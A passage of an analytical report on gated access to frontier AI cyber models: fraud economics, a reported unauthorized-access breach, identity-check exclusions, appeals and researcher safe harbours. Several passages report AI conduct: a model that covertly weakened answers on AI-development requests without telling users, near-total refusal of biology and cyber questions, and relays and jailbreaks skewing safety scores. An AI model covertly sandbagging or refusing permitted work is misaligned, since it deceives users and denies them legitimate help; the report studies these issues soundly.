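
How long the accounts survive matters even more. This is what it would cost to keep 20,000 accounts running for 30 days, ignoring failed purchases and the price of any subscription:

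| Average life of an account | Phone check at $0.26 | Rented identity at $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $1,700 | $200,000 |
| 30 days | $5,200 | $600,000 |
| 7 days | $22,300 | $2.6 million |
| 1 day | $156,000 | $18 million |

A relay that depends on free credits could not easily afford the prices in the right-hand column. Suppose it opens an account to get $5 of free credit and resells that credit at 10% of face value. It earns 50 cents, which covers a phone check but not a $30 identity. A $100 Amazon credit, resold at 5% to 15%, brings in only $5 to $15. An identity check that costs $30 to beat would therefore make this business unprofitable even if the provider never banned an account.

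It would do less against a relay that splits subscriptions, because a flat-price plan can include usage worth far more than the plan costs. A large AI developer could probably afford $600,000 if it wanted the training data badly enough. An attacker who needs only one account would hardly care whether it cost 26 cents or $30. The main obstacle for that attacker is the other evidence that vetted tiers require, such as professional certificates or client references. Nobody seems to have published a market price for a complete false application, though one would surely cost much more than a rented face.

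### Breaches of vetted programmes

The best-documented breach involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially gave only to Project Glasswing members. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. The report relied on documents and one unnamed source. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

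Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, recounts that the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and guessed where the model was on the internet. They made the guess using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for cyberattacks.

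Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence that anything beyond those systems was affected. It doesn't seem to have published the outcome of the investigation. The evidence that outsiders used the model is strong, but the details depend mostly on Bloomberg's reporting.

The group got in through a company that worked for Anthropic, so stricter vetting of Glasswing members would not have stopped the breach. A provider has to apply the same rules to its own suppliers and staff as to its customers. It also has to make the model check that every request is authorized, because a secret address gives little protection.

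There is no publicly established case of an approved Anthropic or OpenAI customer using reduced refusals to attack someone. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one of its misuse cases, which concerned distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable or new, and few organisations had Mythos during most of that period. At the time, the Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so misuse by a verified account would not have involved Mythos.

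Fraudsters also appear to try to use special programmes. In February, Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and startups among the routes fraudsters exploited most often to set up accounts. This was before the Cyber Verification Program, and it doesn't show that any of those accounts had reduced refusals. The fault that led OpenAI to withdraw some approvals shows that a vetted programme can fail to check people properly, but it doesn't show that anyone who lost approval had done harm.

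The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. A provider may not learn that its model helped with an attack, and it has little incentive to publicise a failure of its vetting. Most current tiers are also only a few months old.

### Which defences work against which route

Okta recommends that AI services require a passkey at sign-up, and reports that it has not seen a passkey used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells this kind of protection, and fraudsters may not have used passkeys because they had easier targets. The physical keys that OpenAI requires for approved individuals should make bulk registration harder still, since somebody has to buy and handle each one.

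A physical key protects the login but not the session that follows, so malware can still steal the session token. Device-bound session credentials tie the token to one machine, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere. Okta notes that some browsers now support them, but each website must add support as well. A provider that already requires a physical key for its vetted tiers should add this protection too. Neither measure does much to stop people from sharing their own accounts.

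Providers can catch resale by looking for links between accounts. Anthropic noticed that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. When it finds signs of a relay, it tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts instead of banning them one at a time. It may also require identity checks and ban accounts that don't pass. Looking for links works best against distillation and large relays, which have to send many requests. An attacker who uses three accounts to ask for three parts of an exploit leaves much less evidence, and a relay that mixes many customers' requests makes detection harder.

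Such methods also catch innocent people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and upheld 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, according to *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Fewer than 1 in 250 bans were overturned on appeal. The true error rate could be higher because some honest users never appeal. Account farmers also have little reason to appeal, since they can replace their accounts for pennies.

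Seat limits are meant to reduce the risk that insiders give outsiders access. As an illustration, suppose each approved person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, and that people act independently. In an organisation with 75 seats, the chance that at least one person does so is about 7%. With 25 seats it is about 2.5%. But if 200 organisations each filled 25 seats, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Mythos leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access. Seat limits make a leak less likely at each organisation and easier to trace, but a provider with many approved organisations still has to plan for leaks.

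Losing access hurts most when the account is hard to replace. A relay can replace an ordinary account for less than a dollar, but a testing firm that loses Red Team Access may have spent years building the record that got it approved, and could lose clients as well. The threat of losing access should therefore deter approved firms far more than farmers. It doesn't deter thieves, who have no stake in the account. Short-lived credentials are more useful against theft, although malware that remains on the machine may steal each replacement too.

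Providers can also share what they learn. Anthropic gives technical details of distillation campaigns to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, which helped Anthropic identify them. Sharing is especially useful when a relay reaches Claude through an Amazon or Google account, because the cloud company knows who opened the account and Anthropic may not. Sharing would also help against groups that move between providers, as Z.ai did.

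Not everyone who receives a warning acts on it. Okta told Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, about two addresses used by the relay with 872 users. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one but had declined to act on the other by mid-July. Sharing names would be riskier than sharing technical details, because a mistaken ban at one company could then shut an honest user out of the others too. A reasonable compromise would be to share payment and network patterns freely, but pass on a person's identity only after a human has reviewed the case and the person has had a chance to appeal.

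## Who is left out

Checks that make fake accounts expensive also keep out some honest people. Most of them belong to a few groups, each of which runs into a different rule:

| Group | What keeps them out | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| People without an accepted photo ID | The identity check | General models, or a seat in an approved organisation |
| People whose genuine face or ID the software rejects | The selfie or document check | Another attempt, or a different document |
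| People in unsupported countries | Regional limits and export rules | Open-weight models |
| Under-18s | OpenAI's age rule | General models |
| People working alone | Upper tiers that admit only organisations | The lowest tier |
| New or very small testing firms | Proof of professional standing | The lowest tier |
| Organisations with weak security | Rules on logins, keys and devices | General models, patches and outside help |

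### People without accepted documents

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half of them are children whose births nobody registered. In most regions nearly all adults have an ID, but in sub-Saharan Africa only about 80% do, and the share is below 70% in nine countries there. Women are often less likely than men to have an ID, and the gap reaches 20 percentage points in Niger. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* reports that over 85% of people without ID live in low-income or lower-middle-income countries.

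Few of these people would otherwise apply for help with exploits, so the World Bank's figure greatly overstates how many defenders the rule excludes. The rule is more likely to exclude a refugee with temporary papers or a tester whose passport has expired, because Anthropic refuses expired and temporary paper documents. It also refuses digital IDs, although 89 countries now have digital ID systems (Eichholtzer, 2026, *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*). The World Bank's figure would matter much more if providers began asking for ID before ordinary use. Anthropic already asks some users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities.

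Someone who can't pass the check may still get access through an employer. One administrator applies for the whole organisation and then adds colleagues, who don't apply separately. This helps a refugee with a job at an approved company but not one who freelances.

The age rule is the mildest exclusion. OpenAI rejects anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18, so a skilled 17-year-old bug hunter has to wait until they turn 18.

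### When the software rejects a genuine person

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products that compare a selfie with a photo ID. In the study, run with a US government agency, 3,991 people tried each product on their own phones. The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users and the worst rejected 53.1%.

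Two of the products treated all groups about equally. Another product rejected 15.8% of people overall but more than 21% of Black participants, and a similarly high share of people with the darkest skin. A fourth rejected unusually few Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The study covered the whole process, so a rejection could come from the camera, the document check or the face comparison.

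Later government tests also found large differences between products. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 systems that match selfies to documents. Ten met its minimum standards, but three rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Systems that check the document itself did worse. Four of seven rejected too many genuine IDs, and one rejected over 97% of them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The genuine IDs came from only two US states, so the test provides no evidence about Kenyan or Vietnamese cards. Vendors were anonymous in both studies, so the results don't reveal how often Persona, which checks IDs for Anthropic and OpenAI, rejects genuine users or IDs.

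According to NIST, its researcher Patrick Grother said in 2019 that a wrongful rejection in this kind of check might be "merely an inconvenience" because a second attempt usually fixes it. That is true if the cause was a shaky hand, but a cheap camera or an unfamiliar document will probably cause the same failure again. A product that rejects 15.8% of people would reject only 2.5% twice if attempts were independent, but these repeated causes probably make the share higher. Poor lighting can also affect groups differently, since underexposed photos of dark-skinned people raise the rejection rate, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*.

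Differences between groups are much larger for false matches, in which the software treats two people as the same person. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that among the ten best systems in NIST's tests, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Mislabelled photos and differences in cameras may explain some of the gap. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company told FAS that the difference between racial groups is closer to 1.5 times in practice. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found a ratio of 8.7 between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest rates in one system, and ratios of 2.8 to 3.6 in seven others. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly well established,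 but its size varies a lot between systems.

False matches mostly help thieves who hold someone else's ID. A thief can choose a victim of the same sex, age and ethnicity. In the Homeland Security test, false matches were 11 times as common on the median system when two people shared these traits. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a victim of this fraud might later be unable to verify because the thief has already used their identity.

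### Allies and poorer countries

OpenAI says it can't approve accounts for Daybreak outside supported regions under its current identity and eligibility requirements. Some countries may be left out because a provider can't verify their documents. Others are left out for political reasons, and those exclusions have drawn more criticism.

In a commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel argues that the United States is turning access to AI into a national-security matter. Once officials describe something as an existential threat, a small group can make decisions about it in secret, without the usual debate. Countries excluded from those decisions then have no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. Hurel expects them to respond by building their own models or adopting open Chinese ones, in which case the United States would lose influence and customers.

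Her main evidence is the June export order, which showed that allied users could lose a model overnight. She also cites European plans for home-grown AI, a British industry group's plan for a "sovereign" model, and Singapore's use of Alibaba's Qwen. These examples show that governments want independence, but not that access rules are the reason they want it. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model on her list, was announced in February 2026, before Anthropic restricted Mythos and before the export order.

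Hurel's claim that gatekeeping excludes every country except the United States goes too far. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to partners in more than 15 countries. But her worry about dependence has held up well. In September, Anthropic again released a new Mythos model only to selected US organisations, and others had to wait until October. A European grid operator that wants Anthropic's top tier has to explain which tests of its own grid it can't do with less access, and the US government helps decide whether that reason is good enough.

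Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by six or seven months, and for a poorer country that delay is probably the practical loss from being left out. Its defenders can use the same open models as its attackers, but they don't get the head start that approved defenders elsewhere have. They may also have fewer specialists who can run such a model well.

Hurel accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers and for vetting experts. She wants companies and governments to agree on shared terms and publish what triggers a review and what makes someone a trusted partner. She concedes that standards bodies are slow, so she suggests starting with minimum disclosure rules. Under these rules, governments could still exclude people, but they would have to give a reason that others could challenge.

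### Small firms and organisations with weak security

The smallest and newest firms can't use even the route that Anthropic created for testing firms without accreditation. It requires at least two certified testers and a year of registration, which excludes a freelancer with a one-person company and a firm that opened eight months ago. Either could still get access with a recent credit, in the firm's name, for finding a flaw.

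In-house teams can also fail to qualify. To get Red Team Access, a company has to prove that it has a security programme, for example with an audit certificate, an annual report that covers cybersecurity, or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. A small manufacturer may employ a capable tester but have none of these, though it can still use the lower tier.

Security requirements are sensible, but they also keep out organisations that know their security is poor and want help improving it. A hospital with one IT administrator, for example, may struggle to meet the device and network rules for Red Team Access, or even the stricter login rules that apply to Anthropic's lowest tier from December 15.

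Some exclusions result from how the services work and are unrelated to the applicant. Anthropic can't yet admit most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of safety alerts. Only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can join. At OpenAI, individual applicants must turn on a security setting that isn't available for employer-managed accounts, so an employee whose company hasn't applied may need a separate personal account.

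### Do AI companies now choose the winners?

Axios argues that AI companies have become cybersecurity's "kingmakers". Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the best models. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

The first partners included large companies that sell security products, such as Cisco and CrowdStrike (Fortune, 2026). Approved firms present their access as an advantage. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security company, told SecurityBrief that verified access lets its teams reason about attacks in as much depth as an adversary would.

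This shows that firms value access, but not that those without it are losing business. Axios said to watch whether approved users would find flaws and build products that others couldn't match, and no public comparison seems to have settled that. Since October, uninvited firms can also apply to Anthropic for access, which weakens the argument considerably.

Anthropic's own product is better evidence for the argument. Anthropic began running its Claude Security scanner on Mythos 5 on August 21. A start-up with a competing scanner could register interest in using the model, but in early October Anthropic was still not reviewing applications from approved customers who wanted to sell products built on the restricted models. So for at least six weeks, Anthropic was selling a scanner while deciding which rival scanners could use the same model. It has since begun accepting applications for some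 defensive products.

Anthropic had a good safety reason for going slowly, because a product that passes its access on to others could undo the vetting. But the same delay would help a company that wanted to protect its own product, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind it. Fixed deadlines and published criteria for product approvals would make favouritism harder, with little loss of safety.

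### The case for keeping the gate

People who are shut out by access checks may still be better off with the checks in place, because they are often the people attackers would target. A clinic that can't qualify for an exploit-writing model is also poorly equipped to defend itself against attackers who use one. If a provider dropped its checks to let the clinic in, it would also let in criminals who extort clinics.

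This reply is strong, but it depends on where the harm would fall. Suppose a provider can't verify anyone in a certain country, where 1,000 people want access and 3% of them are malicious. The admission rule's invented values assign 1 unit of benefit to each legitimate user and 100 units of harm to each malicious one, so admitting everyone would do 970 units of good and 3,000 of harm. Refusing them is right for the world as a whole. But if all the benefit stayed in that country and only a quarter of the harm fell there, admitting everyone would bring its people 970 units of benefit and 750 of harm. Under a refusal, they would be giving up protection mainly for the sake of people elsewhere, so they would have a fair claim to some help in return.

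Some of that help comes through shared software. Fortune reported that Project Glasswing let maintainers of critical software use Mythos Preview to scan open-source code as well as their own. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration that found and patched hundreds of flaws in Linux, which runs much of the internet. Anyone who installs those patches benefits without applying for access.

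Other help comes through products and services, such as scans by Claude Security and tests by approved firms. Anthropic offers the scans only on its Enterprise plan and charges for them as ordinary usage. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, on top of $4 million it had already donated.

### Is protection without access enough?

People whose phones and laptops update automatically probably lose little by not having access to an exploit-writing model. They could do little with one, and they get the security fixes anyway.

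A hospital that runs old equipment or postpones updates is in a worse position. Patches and code scans are unlikely to correct its configuration mistakes. Published fixes can increase the danger for anyone slow to install them, because attackers can turn them into exploits, as GLM‑5.3 did with Mozilla's. If approved defenders find more flaws, a slow hospital has more patches to install and less time to do it.

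Hiring an approved firm would solve much of this, because the firm's staff could test the hospital's actual systems. But the hospital would have to find the money, and in some countries it may also struggle to find an approved firm.

O'Shei argues that approved companies get a head start while the independent volunteers who maintain free software are left "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". His post is an opinion piece without data, and it concerns GPT‑6 Cyber, which only approved organisations can use. Maintainers can apply as individuals to the lowest tier of both companies' programmes, so they aren't shut out completely. But he is right that flaws must be fixed as well as found. Anthropic's $35 million is in credits for using Claude, which can help volunteers write patches, but the credits can't pay them for the time they spend checking those patches.

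Protection without access works well for organisations that install updates promptly and whose software is maintained by someone else, but poorly when the weakness is in their own systems. A provider that turns such organisations away could subsidise testing of those systems by an approved firm.

### Refusals and appeals

An approved applicant learns fairly precisely what has changed. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a letter to an applicant at Fintable, names the account and says that basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work will no longer be blocked by default.

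Anthropic promises to email applicants a decision or a request for more information, but its rules don't commit it to explaining a refusal. In October it published five factors that can count against an organisation, including the nature of its work and whether Anthropic can confirm what it does. These factors are so broad that a refused organisation might not be able to tell which one applied. It can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but it may have to guess what was missing.

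Anthropic has a help form for failed identity checks and an appeal form for banned accounts, but it doesn't describe a separate appeal for people it has refused a tier. OpenAI doesn't explain failed verification checks, but when an individual loses access because of a change in their security settings or plan, it tells them which requirement they no longer meet and how to fix it.

Appeals matter because people can lose access without having done anything wrong. OpenAI apologised to those who lost access through a fault in its verification, but it reviews their new applications under its current eligibility requirements, which could be stricter than the ones they first met.

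Banks are a useful but imperfect comparison. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a loan application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. US banks generally don't have to explain why they refuse someone an ordinary account, but if they relied on a consumer report, they must say so, and the applicant can dispute errors in it.

The European Union goes further, giving legal residents a right to a basic bank account under its 2014 Payment Accounts Directive. A bank that refuses one must normally explain how to complain to the regulator and give the specific reason in writing, unless disclosing the reason would harm national security or break anti-money-laundering rules. The bank must usually give two months' notice before closing a basic account, but it can close the account immediately if the customer deliberately used it for crime.

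A right to an explanation for being refused is easier to defend than a right to access, which would be hard to justify because nobody needs an exploit-writing model the way they need a bank account. AI companies have good reason to hide how they spot a forged passport, but not to hide that a certificate link didn't work, a country is unsupported or a security control is missing. Telling honest applicants about such problems would save them from guessing and would help attackers very little.

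The European rule on closing accounts would also suit AI providers. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it needs to act immediately when an account appears to be attacking someone. When the problem is an expired certificate or a disputed client contract, it could give notice and have a second reviewer check the case before a testing firm loses a tool it uses for paying clients.

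## Effects on independent research

Academics, journalists and non-profit evaluators study AI models in different ways, and account checks affect some of that work far more than the rest. A security researcher may need a restricted ability as a tool, for example to write exploits. A red-teamer tests a model's safeguards by trying to break them. Someone who publishes a benchmark score or an experiment needs others to be able to repeat it.

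| Condition of access | Using a restricted ability | Testing safeguards | Work that others repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Let in researchers who pass | Tell the company who is testing it | Anyone repeating the work has to pass too |
| Retained data | May include unpublished flaws | Can show the company an attack before publication | May expose secret test questions |
| Limits on use | Keep individuals out of exploit development | Often forbid the attacks under study | Scores change when the blocks change |
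| Approval the company can withdraw | A project may stop halfway | A tester may fear losing access over a bad result | Nobody may be able to check an old result |

### Using a restricted ability

Researchers who need a restricted ability have the most to gain from verification. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the benchmarking company Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5 in June and reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A researcher facing the same refusals today could apply for one of Anthropic's verified programmes, and the lowest security tier is open to individuals.

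Some outside evaluators get much more access. Anthropic lets certain partners run unreleased models without cyber safeguards if they meet set requirements. AISI needed models with their safeguards off to find out that GPT‑6.2 Astra could take over AISI's hardest test network, which nobody could have learned from an ordinary account. Both cases show approval making research possible, but the evaluators were established organisations working with the labs, so these cases are weaker evidence about an academic who applies alone.

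A university security group may have difficulty getting and keeping access to the higher tiers. Anthropic accepts applications from universities, but its lists of evidence for Red Team Access are written for in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. A group that studies how well models write exploits does offensive work but is none of these. Anthropic's reviewers may be flexible, but the group can't tell from the rules what evidence to prepare. Approval also doesn't transfer between organisations, so a researcher who changes universities may have to stop work until the new one is approved.

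### Testing a model's safeguards

Approval is less useful for testing safeguards, because it removes some of the safeguards the researcher wants to test. To learn whether a criminal could get an exploit from an ordinary account, a researcher has to attack an ordinary account. That may mean sending hundreds of variations of one prompt, which Anthropic gives as an example of suspicious behaviour.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described how the risk of losing an account discourages research. The leading companies' terms of service banned jailbreaking and let them close accounts without giving a reason. The paper reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing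 images. Some researchers chose milder attacks or less sensitive subjects to avoid penalties.

This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, and shows that suspensions happened but not how often. The researchers withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, and they acknowledge that their sample excludes anyone who was deterred from the work altogether.

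Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith, waive the terms that forbid such testing, and treat the work as authorised under US computer-crime law. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, offer an appeal if it did, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to use possible harm to the company as a reason to limit research.

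An attacker who got caught could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal bases protection on how people act rather than who they are. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep dangerous details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith in a dispute.

Judging conduct afterwards works well enough when the worst result is an offensive paragraph, but it comes too late when somebody has already used a working exploit. Longpre and colleagues also propose having universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, which suits such cases better. Each institution would have its own traceable API keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Access would still depend on trust, but the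 AI company would no longer pick the individual researchers. It could still pick only friendly institutions, as Longpre and colleagues concede.

### What companies and governments have adopted

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, another AI developer, allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The Federation of American Scientists reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024. Almost a year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

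In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published the closest thing to an industry standard, its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Companies that adopt it promise to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, take no legal action against the researcher, and speak up for the researcher if someone else sues. The statement covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it contains no explicit promise to leave accounts open, which was the point of the technical half.

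Anthropic runs its bug bounty on HackerOne, but its May 2026 policy doesn't mention adopting the AI safe harbour. Under the policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the bounty and asks people to report them by email. It protects researchers from legal action only if it decides, in its "sole determination", that they acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticised much the same condition two years earlier.

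The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March also excludes jailbreaks. It rewards people who find ways to hijack another user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers manipulating "account trust signals" and evading bans, so outsiders can earn money by finding weaknesses in the account checks. OpenAI runs separate bounties for jailbreaks that could produce dangerous biological content, but it chooses who may take part and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

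US government policy has changed less. In 2022 the Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For instance, testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as security research.

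Copyright law is another worry because it restricts bypassing technical locks on protected works. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, an official said an exemption would not have solved the problems the petitioners described. That seems right about account suspensions, since a copyright exemption cannot make a company reopen an account. The deadline for new petitions in the current three-year round passed in August 2026.

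The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. This requirement could ensure that outsiders test a model, but it wouldn't by itself protect a researcher who tests one uninvited.

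### What researcher programmes offer

Most programmes that companies advertise to researchers provide funding, usually as free usage credits, but don't loosen safeguards. Under terms from May 2025, Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave credits for work on AI safety but no access to unreleased or experimental models. The *Researcher Access Program Application*, a form from early 2025 that appears to be OpenAI's, offered subsidised use to researchers in countries the company's API supports.

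Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives credits mainly for biology and requires applicants to pass a biosecurity review. It excludes applicants from some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. Participants must take part in surveys and interviews, and must let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising indefinitely. A biologist may not mind this, but it is uncomfortable for anyone who later wants to criticise the company.

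OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets the applicants and commissions the tests, and that some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. The network can find flaws before a release, but OpenAI decides what the members look at. A researcher who wants to study jailbreaks independently needs assurance that she won't lose her account, and neither credits nor commissioned work provides that.

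### When a provider approves its own critics

A company that approves its own testers has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from favourable results and can turn away people who seem likely to produce unfavourable ones. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programmes, while some applicants without connections never heard back. There seems to be no documented case of a company refusing someone a security tier because of past criticism, but such a case would be hard to prove when the company doesn't have to explain its refusals.

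A restriction can mislead researchers without shutting anyone out. In June 2026, Anthropic's 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) recounts the protests that followed. Anthropic had estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It apologised within a day and said it would make the limit visible.

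Making the blocks visible was an improvement, because researchers can leave blocked answers out of their results. A hidden block would have made the model look less capable than it was. The change did not resolve the complaint from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, that Anthropic could use its best model for research it was hindering elsewhere. Many of the people a company blocks from using its model for AI development are its competitors, while those it blocks from working on exploits are mostly strangers. Anthropic's verification programmes for security and life sciences don't exempt these competitors from the limit on AI development.

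Outside evaluation before a release also depends on the company's goodwill. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, notes that several companies have voluntarily given evaluators early access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best current assessments lack features standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a system to continuous checks designed to catch deception by the company. Auditors at every level would need secure access to confidential information, so these audits would supplement public research without replacing it.

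### Papers built on relays

Researchers who can't get or afford official access sometimes buy access from relays. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in published work. They started with the 2,113 papers with public code accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL. In that code they found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of these (23%) used at least one relay. They then searched GitHub for the relays' addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up.

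The search found 17 relays and 187 papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where some models aren't officially available. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the relays, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study was written.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the 17 relays in depth, with eight models at each. Google's Gemini‑2.5‑flash had the most striking result. It scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, through Google's own service, but averaged about 37% through the relays. On a legal test, its accuracy fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. Other models' scores fell less, and one relay averaged only 2.6 points below the official services in maths and science.

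The researchers also checked which model was answering by comparing its replies to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 matched the wrong model. For example, "GPT‑5" from two relays most resembled a small open-weight model. The method was right 96% of the time on test services where the researchers knew the true model.

Gemini‑2.5‑flash passed this check at all three relays, so a swapped model probably doesn't explain why its scores fell so far on the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. A researcher who had verified the model's identity could therefore still have published badly wrong results.

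Safety results were also unreliable. One jailbreak averaged a harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official Gemini‑2.5‑flash but only about 0.67 through the relays, so a study that used a relay would have made the model look safer than it was. In another test, GPT‑5‑mini's harmfulness score was twice as high through one relay as it was officially, though both scores were very low.

The study is good evidence that many researchers work around official access and that some of them may not know what they are measuring. It doesn't show that any of the 187 papers is wrong, because it did not rerun their experiments. It also doesn't distinguish people shut out by their location from people who wanted a lower price.

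The study provides even less evidence about vetted tiers. It tested only ordinary models, where the barriers were location, payment and cost, not proof of trustworthiness. It didn't examine whether relays sell access to models with reduced refusals, or whether a researcher turned down for a vetted tier would look for such access. A similar pattern is plausible for restricted models, but the study can't confirm it.

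Zhang and colleagues recommend official access wherever it is available. They say researchers who must use a relay should name it, test it before and during the study, and publish the raw responses. They also suggest having a co-author in a supported country run the official queries, which is cheap and would solve much of the problem for ordinary models.

### Scores that nobody can repeat

Official access doesn't guarantee an accurate measurement either. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a question, it either went unanswered or went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% and second place when it credited the model with Opus's answers. When it counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 came 94th with 55.56%, a score that mostly reflects how often the classifiers flagged questions.

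ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic kept prompts for 30 days. It requires every provider it tests to keep none of its data, so that the private puzzles stay private. About six weeks after declining, it published scores for Claude Opus 5, so the dispute did not affect all of Anthropic's models.

A vetted evaluator could avoid some of the blocks, but the score would then describe a system that most people can't use. Anyone checking the score would need the same approval, model and safeguard settings. Providers change these settings often and eventually retire the models. Once GPT‑5.5‑Cyber leaves OpenAI's developer service in February, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat an experiment that used it there.

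Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Researchers can keep the same model file for years, examine its inner workings, and work without an account that could be suspended. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that much independent safety research already used Meta's Llama models for this reason. An open model is often the better choice for studying how an attack works in general.

Testing an open-weight model can't show whether a particular company's access restrictions work, because the downloaded file doesn't include that company's classifiers, monitoring or account rules. The strongest closed models are also some months ahead of open ones at hacking. Researchers can use both kinds of model, as Zhang and colleagues did when they developed a jailbreak on a small Llama model and then tried it on commercial models. Others can freely repeat the work on Llama, but repeating the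 commercial tests requires an account that the provider is willing to leave open.

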